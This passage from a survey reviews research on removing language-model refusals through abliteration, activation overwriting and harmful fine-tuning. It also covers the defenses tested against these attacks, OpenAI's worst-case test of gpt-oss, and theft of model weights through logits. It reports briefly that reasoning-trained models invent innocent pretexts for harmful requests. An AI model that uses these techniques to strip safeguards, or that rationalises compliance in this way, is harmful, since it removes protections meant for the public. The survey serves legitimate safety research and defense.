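*Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model for this. The attacker has the weights, controls the software, and can read and overwrite activations between layers, but does not edit the weights and has too little data and computing power for fine-tuning. This description fits someone running a downloaded model on a home workstation, or someone who controls a company's own server or a research system built to record activations, but not a customer who can only send text.

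Their attack borrows activations from a harmless request worded almost the same as the harmful one. On Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, it produced usable answers to 30% of 520 harmful requests. This measure is stricter than the one most papers use, because a person had to judge that an answer was actionable, not just that the model hadn't refused. But the researchers tried 32 versions of the attack on each request and counted a success if any of the three top-ranked answers was usable. They also wrote each harmless request by hand, so the 30% applies to an attacker who has few requests and is willing to spend time on each. Only 11% of the requests concerned weapons or killing, and most of the rest were about cyberattacks, misinformation or discrimination.

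Someone who can overwrite a model's activations on their own computer can also edit its weights, so run-time attacks add little for that person. These attacks may matter more on a shared server, where the operator could not detect them by comparing the stored weights with the originals.

### Whether one direction is enough

Researchers soon disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions using gradients rather than averaged activations. Each direction had to pass three tests: removing it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

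They found many such directions, grouped in cones. A cone contains every direction that one can make by combining a few basic directions in positive amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

If the basic directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (0.6, 0.8) would be in the cone and (−0.6, 0.8) would not. The researchers found cones with up to five basic directions. Removing one direction can change how strongly another appears, even when the two are at right angles, because later layers mix them. The researchers still found several independent directions under a stricter definition that rules this out, and they concluded that models have more than one refusal mechanism.

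In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal direction is clearly different for different kinds of refusal. Besides harmful requests, models decline questions that are too vague, tasks beyond their abilities, and requests that treat them as human. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 such categories and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6.

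Yet adding any one of these directions had almost the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportions whichever direction they added. The style of refusal differed. One direction produced appeals to policy, for example, while another produced requests for more information. The effects of removing a direction were less uniform. Removing the safety direction suppressed most refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it had other reasons to decline.

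These findings undermine the idea that refusal is one simple thing inside a model, but they should not reassure developers much. Every direction in one of Wollschläger and colleagues' cones works on its own, so an attacker needs to find only one. The model may still decline vague questions, but that doesn't hinder an attacker who wants help with a weapon.

Newer models could still be harder to edit. The developer of one editing method has said that removing a direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on recent ones. Young (2026) tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer models, using a separate model to judge their answers to 972 harmful requests. After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one. After edits with the developer's method,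 which changes the weights without estimating a direction, the newer model kept between 26 points less and 34 points more.

So there was no general trend toward resistance. Young ran most of the edits only once, and some of these differences could be chance, since repeated runs on the same model varied considerably. The 37-point rise, in the OLMo family, is the best supported. But on that pair, the method that doesn't use a direction left the newer model refusing slightly less often than the older one. Four of eight edited copies published by other people also refused less often than Young's best edit of the same model, which suggests that some of the remaining refusals came from a limited search and would not stop a more persistent attacker.

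### Side effects of the edit

Removing the refusal direction may affect more than refusals, although people who distribute abliterated models often present the edit as removing nothing else. In the two-number example, the edit moves the harmless mean from (1, 1) to (0, 1). This happens because activations for ordinary requests also have a component along the refusal direction, and later layers may use that component for something else.

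Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the standard refusal direction lowered the TruthfulQA scores of seven models by between 3.0 and 8.3 percentage points. When they instead removed directions they had trained to leave harmless answers alone, the drop was 40% smaller on average. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the caution that helps a model answer them may overlap with the caution that makes it refuse.

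*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, December 2025) compared four public tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool ran on every model, so most of the measurements cover only some of the models. For one tool, Young counted how many of 100 harmful requests each of eight models still refused, and measured how much the edit had changed the models' behavior on harmless requests.

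The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the original model's probabilities P for the next token with the edited model's probabilities Q:

D = Σ P log(P / Q)

If the two models give identical probabilities, D is 0. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each, D is about 0.04 when the edited model gives them 64% and 36%, and about 1.6 when it gives them 99% and 1%.

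Young's results covered nearly the same range, from 0.043 to 1.646. The number of refusals left ranged from 2 to 54 out of 100. The models that changed most also tended to keep the most refusals, apparently because some models are harder to edit cleanly, so the results don't suggest a trade-off in which more damaging edits remove more refusals.

The largest losses were in mathematics. On a test of school word problems, Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 70.89% before editing. One tool cut this by 18.81 points, to 52.08%. Another raised it by 1.51 points, a change small enough to be chance. On average across three models, the first tool lowered scores by 7.81 points and two others lowered them by less than 0.3 points each. Much of the damage therefore depends on how someone carries out the edit, and the $5 estimate does not indicate the quality of the result.

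These were single runs, and Young counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. A check with a trained classifier suggested that this method understated how well the edits worked, because many responses kept a disclaimer but still answered the request. The share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse was 72.2% by the phrase count and 95.7% by the classifier.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) examined how an edited model makes decisions, whereas standard tests mostly measure what a model can do. Models played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a stock would rise or fall. The study tested two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each in its original form and in an abliterated version from the same publisher. All four models got identical instructions and evidence on 60 Warsaw stocks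 in each of 18 weeks and made each decision five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

The original models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect of abliteration. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The abliterated models didn't invest better overall. Gemma's abliterated version did better than the original in weeks when the market rose and worse in weeks when it fell, as one would expect from a model that bets on rises more often.

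Removing the refusal direction lowered Gemma's stated confidence by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised Qwen's by 0.109. A simple theory that the edit makes models bolder does not explain both results.

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, which clearly confirmed only the shift toward optimism. A prediction about very low confidence ratings failed because almost none of the models gave such ratings. The third prediction was that edited models would express less doubt in words. They did use fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty", but Fafuła chose the word list only after the run and so treats this result as exploratory. Fafuła also discarded an entire run of the edited Gemma after finding that an outdated formatting file had garbled the model's instructions.

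The optimism result is fairly solid for these two models. The study can't show that the refusal direction itself carries caution, because it didn't compare removing that direction with an unrelated edit of the same size. Either way, an AI agent built on an abliterated model may make different decisions than one built on the original, even in areas unrelated to refusal.

Abliteration adds no knowledge. Young cites a result in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 46% to 50%.

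### Defenses

Abliteration depends on estimating the refusal direction, so most defenses try either to make that estimate inaccurate or to keep the model refusing after the direction is removed. A developer has to apply these defenses before releasing the model.

Some safeguards for open-weight models make it hard to fine-tune a model on harmful data. They assume that an attacker has to teach the model something, and they were not designed to resist abliteration. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two of these safeguards against abliteration and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The scoring for abliteration favored the attacker, who could try many versions of the edit on each request and needed only one to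 work, but a real attacker with a downloaded model can do the same. The researchers then added simulated abliteration to the training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%.

Hiding the refusal signal has had mixed results. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusted the parts of the model that use them. After abliteration, the defense left the refusal score 2.16 points higher on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 points higher on Gemma-2-9B than it was without the defense, but it reduced Gemma's usefulness more than Llama's.

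Muhamed and colleagues add a decoy by altering a few little-used parts of the model so that harmful requests produce a large signal unrelated to refusal. In the two-number example, the real difference between the means is (2, 0). If the decoy adds 20 to the second number on harmful requests, the difference becomes (2, 20), and the attacker's estimate of r shifts from (1, 0) to about (0.10, 0.995). The attacker then removes mainly the decoy. Adding the decoy takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for defenses that retrain the model.

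The researchers compared it with other defenses on Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Defense | Basic removal | Automated search for the best edit | Persistent attacker | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not reported | 94.8% |
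| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT (trains the model to refuse with the direction removed) | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend (reshapes activations through training) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |

All four defenses look excellent against basic removal, but a persistent attacker who keeps estimating and removing directions succeeded more than half the time against each of them. The decoy defense's result is for a version with several decoys, which the researchers built to withstand repeated attempts. ReFAT's 60% attack success rate makes it look more protective than it was, because the quality of the model's writing collapsed under attack and nonsense is scored as safe.

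Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the decoy but has never had a copy of the model without it. This is reasonable for a new release, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

The broadest comparison so far is by researchers at J.P. Morgan. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defenses, including their own, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their defense trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction. It measures how far apart they are with

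s = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means along r, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances, which measure how widely the requests spread around each mean. With means of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.25, s is 8. If training moves the means to 2.1 and 1.9, s falls to 0.08, and an attacker who compares the means finds little to remove. The training also rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so refusal has to depend on something else.

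Brugere and colleagues multiplied the safety score by measures of coherence, helpfulness and retained knowledge, so a model that answers everything with gibberish scores 0 even if it is safe. Their defense averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best and 0.469 for no defense. Each of the other six defenses did worse than no defense on at least one model, and ReFAT did so on five of the eight. Some defenses looked safe only because they had damaged the model. Truong's method nearly eliminated harmful answers on a small Gemma model, but only 17% of that model's answers addressed the question. Another defense nearly eliminated them on a small Llama model, but that model then refused 86% of harmless requests.

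The result for their own defense needs more caution because the same team designed the defense and the test. Most of the attacks estimated the direction from requests that largely overlapped with those used to train the defense, although the defense also held when the requests were entirely different. More importantly, the team did not test an attacker who keeps optimizing the direction on the defended model, and a similar attack broke every defense in the table above. Neither team tested fine-tuning.

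## Fine-tuning away safeguards, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Like abliteration, fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, but it can also teach it things it did not know. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result.

### Ten examples and 20 cents

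By then, researchers had known for about two years that safety training is easy to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones not in the examples. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but 100 or fewer removed most of its effect in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains only a small number of added weights.

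Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though less than harmful datasets did, so screening the training examples for harmful text is not a reliable protection. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

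Training a model to reason can have the same effect. In *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) drew attention to *Self-Jailbreaking*, a paper on models given extra training on mathematics or code. In their written reasoning, these models invented innocent explanations for harmful requests. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, for example, one assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data prevented this.

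### Why refusals are easy to undo

Fine-tuning uses nearly the same loss as GCG, but it makes the chosen answers more likely by changing the model's weights instead of the prompt. This gives it far more values to adjust.

To give a dangerous answer, a model has to attempt one and also has to know enough to get it right:

P(correct answer) = P(attempt) × P(correct, given an attempt)

Suppose a model attempts 2% of dangerous questions and gets 60% of those attempts right, so it answers 1.2% of all the questions correctly. If fine-tuning raises the attempts to 95% without adding any knowledge, the model answers 57% of the questions correctly. If the model had so little relevant knowledge that only 5% of its attempts were right, the same fine-tuning would bring it to just under 5%.

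Refusal training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful requests and leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities. Further fine-tuning can quickly remove the wrapper.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

When Google and Meta released open-weight models in 2024, they reported how often the released versions refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would modify the released version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss came out, found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers had thoroughly tested what their models could do without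 safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors the ones that score well.

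OpenAI's researchers began by training the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on tests of general ability. The researchers then tried to increase its capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the danger level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

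OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below this level. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see how much the release would add to what anyone could already download.

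### Results in biology

The biology version of gpt-oss had a web browser and extra training on biology. It took four tests inside OpenAI.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
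| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 on the Gryphon test because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version outscored the human experts. Some of the improvement in biology therefore came from removing refusals and some from greater ability. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this.

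SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. So the claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is true of OpenAI's internal tests as a whole, but not of every biology test.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could do. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. These tests measure skills an attacker would need, but they do not show whether a novice could use the model to make a pathogen.

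### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They tested it on a separate set of professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks, where an attack takes several steps.

Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly after training, but the change could be due to chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks.

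The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early on a promising approach. The model had already had extensive training in working as an agent, which may be why more such training made little difference.

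An attacker can also let a model try again and again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of challenges solved within k attempts:

S = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. α is 1 if attempts are independent. In that case, if p is 1%, there is a 97.5% chance that at least one of 367 attempts succeeds. If α is 0.5, the chance falls to 17.5%. From the real scores, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

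### The release decision and the limits of the test

OpenAI released the weights. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to that decision because gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. They described their training methods only in general terms and kept the fine-tuned models private.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, and other developers could reasonably copy it. But it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. It shows how far one skilled team got with the methods of mid-2025. A less skilled attacker using similar methods is unlikely to have done much better, but the test cannot rule out that someone eventually will. The researchers list several reasons they may have fallen short, including small training sets, basic tools and no further training on the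 kinds of documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so an attacker in 2027 can use that year's methods on a model from 2025. The danger from an old model is still limited, because an attacker with better methods would probably use them on a newer, more capable model.

Comparing each release only with what is already available can also hide how much risk builds up over many releases. If every new open-weight model scores 3 points above the last, no single release looks important, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release. They also expect that even small open-weight models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer could then no longer justify releasing such a model by showing that it is weaker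 than a closed model rated below High.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If attackers can undo refusal training, a developer might try to train a model whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its main version first suppresses dangerous knowledge and then tries to stop attackers from recovering it. During training, TAR simulates short fine-tuning attacks, measures how dangerous the model becomes, and changes the starting weights so that the next attack will achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimize

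λ₁ E[D(attack(θ))] + λ₂ R(θ)

D measures how much dangerous ability the model has after an attack, and E averages this over different attacks. R measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

Suppose two versions of a model look equally safe before an attack. Afterwards, D is 0.70 for version A and 0.35 for version B, while R is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. With both λs set to 1, the total is 0.80 for A and 0.55 for B, so TAR selects B, which has the lower total. A method that didn't simulate an attack would select A because A does less damage to ordinary abilities.

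Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing would score about 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before fine-tuning and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks, while models with other defenses recovered to more than 61%. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

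Researchers often report durability in training steps, or single updates to the weights. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and a later version claims only hundreds. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. Some runs failed, as the TAR paper had reported, but the best run of each attack recovered a score above 60%, which matters because an attacker can also repeat an attack and keep the best result.

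The defended model also lost much of its usefulness. Its score on school mathematics problems fell to nearly zero, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It also complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. One common rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes.

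Safeguards have done no better in later tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses, and searched for the most effective version of each attack. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and ignored attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request but be no use to an attacker. Without the limit, the version of one model that looked most harmful had dropped from 59% to 18% on that test.

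Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model had lost more than half of its general ability before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some of the defenses did much better against a weaker attack that used less training and few harmful examples. On one model, the Booster defense cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses may therefore be useful where an operator can limit how much training a customer does, but nobody can limit the training of a downloaded copy.

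Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Kuo and colleagues used abliteration to defeat two safeguards: a version of TAR that protects refusals, and SEAM, which is designed to make a model useless if someone trains it on harmful data. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration succeeded 26% of the time against TAR and 73% against SEAM. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

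### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data and left another's unfiltered.

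The first filter looked for documents with at least two terms from a list. In one version, a trained classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about biological threats. The models still did poorly on questions about the subject after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breakers, the defense meant to disrupt a model's activations on harmful material.

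An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions well. Circuit breakers reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness may matter less because someone who already has the right document gains less from a model. It could matter more for models that are good at finding and combining documents by themselves.

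The 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than the computing power. The dataset and test they used, which contain only relatively harmless related material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

The models were also small and not very capable, and the researchers measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions. Filtering does not seem to work for every kind of harm, either. Models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist attacks better than other models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

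OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. But gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the number of documents on a subject is very different from removing almost all of them. It does suggest that developers should measure a filtered model's knowledge rather than assume the filter worked.

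### Using weight attacks to test closed models

Fine-tuning attacks can also help developers who never release their weights. If fine-tuning cannot bring out a dangerous ability, a prompt probably cannot either.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 65 versions of one Llama 3 model. They used eight methods to make the model "unlearn" dangerous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks through prompts and six on weights or activations. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions for the original model and for versions made with four of the methods. The last column shows the quality of the model's ordinary answers, scored up to a maximum of 1.

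| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

In the model with circuit breakers, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that had seemed to be gone when the model was tested only through prompts. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but the model trained with it could barely write.

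For each of 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of them, and it did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning results therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not a precise one. With ELM, for example, fine-tuning recovered all of the lost score, while the best prompt attack recovered less than a third.

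Other attacks were better at predicting which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. These included changing the activations, removing some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. The researchers also used four other attacks to predict the results of the worst prompt attack. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four included attacks on the model's internals.

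The evidence is weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues also tested nine models fine-tuned from the same Llama 3 model, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but with so few models there was no clear correlation between how well the two methods worked. If a dangerous ability stays hidden after serious fine-tuning, the developer can be somewhat reassured. If it comes back, the developer knows the ability is still in the weights, but not whether a customer could reach it with a prompt.

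## Partial access to closed models, and theft of weights

Abliteration requires a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed service don't have. But some services have given customers more than text, and in March 2024 researchers used this extra information to recover part of the weights of commercial models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack to extract precise information about such a model's weights through a service's ordinary interface.

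The attack shows that any paying customer can extract some of a closed model's internals, and that a company can stop such a leak by changing its service. It is not a jailbreak, since it doesn't make a model produce anything forbidden.

### How logits reveal a model's size

The last layer of a language model turns a list of h activations into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The number h is the model's hidden size, or width, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. The calculation is

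logits = W g

where g is the list of activations and W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token. Since all the logits come from only h numbers, they can't vary freely.

Suppose a model has five tokens and h = 2.

| Token | Row of W | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | g₁ |
| B | (0, 1) | g₂ |
| C | (1, 1) | g₁ + g₂ |
| D | (2, 1) | 2g₁ + g₂ |
| E | (1, −1) | g₁ − g₂ |

If one prompt produces the activations (1, 2), the logits are (1, 2, 3, 4, −1). A second prompt with activations (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 7, 2). A third with activations (4, 3) gives (4, 3, 7, 11, 1), which is the sum of the first two lists. Any other prompt will also give a multiple of the first list plus a multiple of the second. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore work out that h is 2. If h were 3, the third list would almost certainly not be a combination of the first two.

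The same reasoning works for a real model. Each new prompt adds an independent list of logits until there are h of them, and after that the lists add nothing. Because computers round their numbers, the later lists actually add a tiny amount, so the researchers looked for the point where the amount suddenly drops. On five of six open models, their estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, but for which they estimated 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

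The lists also reveal most of the information in W. In the example, an attacker could describe each token by its logits on the first two prompts, which gives (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B and (3, 4) for C. These pairs differ from the real rows of W but have the same relationships, so C is still the sum of A and B. The attacker can't learn which coordinates the model uses internally, and Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of this kind of model.

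### What the attack recovered

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. But OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By using both features over enough queries, a customer could recover every logit. The researchers got OpenAI's permission and tried the attack on five of its models.

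| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not carried out) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not carried out) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they agreed. They published the other three because OpenAI was already retiring those models.

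The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers. They also knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although a model's width gives some indication of its total size. Someone who wants to compute gradients, remove a refusal direction or fine-tune the model on their own computer needs the other layers too.

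### How the companies fixed it

The researchers warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others that a variant of the attack might affect. They deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models and published only after the affected companies had defenses in place.

The simplest fix was to stop customers from adjusting token scores, but some had good reasons to adjust them, such as forcing answers into a fixed format. A company could instead forbid customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also add random noise to the scores, which would make them somewhat less useful. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI and Google both introduced measures of this general kind.

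This is about as well as coordinated disclosure can go. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they presumably had little trouble reaching the right people. Each company could also protect all its customers' access points at once, without retraining a model. Another group found the same flaw independently at about the same time, so staying quiet probably would not have kept it secret for long.

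Grey-box features have also helped with jailbreaks. Token probabilities make it easier to optimize a prompt against a closed model, and the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company can stop attacks that depend on either feature by limiting or withdrawing it, but honest customers then lose it too.

A company can't withdraw the answers themselves, and a competitor can train a new model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Distillation copies a model's behavior, not its weights, but the attacker has full access to the imitation, and attacks built on it may transfer to the original. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a notice from September 30, 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing weights through an interface is more dangerous to developers than distillation.

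### Stealing all the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's complete weights can do anything to it that people can do to open-weight models. The theft could be worse than a deliberate release, because a developer that expects to keep a model behind classifiers has less reason to filter dangerous knowledge out of it.

RAND, a US research organization, studied this threat in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cited as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs far less, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

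RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Extraction through an interface and distillation are two of them. Most of the others could be used against any company with valuable secrets, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers, bribery, extortion, and having spies apply for jobs. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies.

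RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
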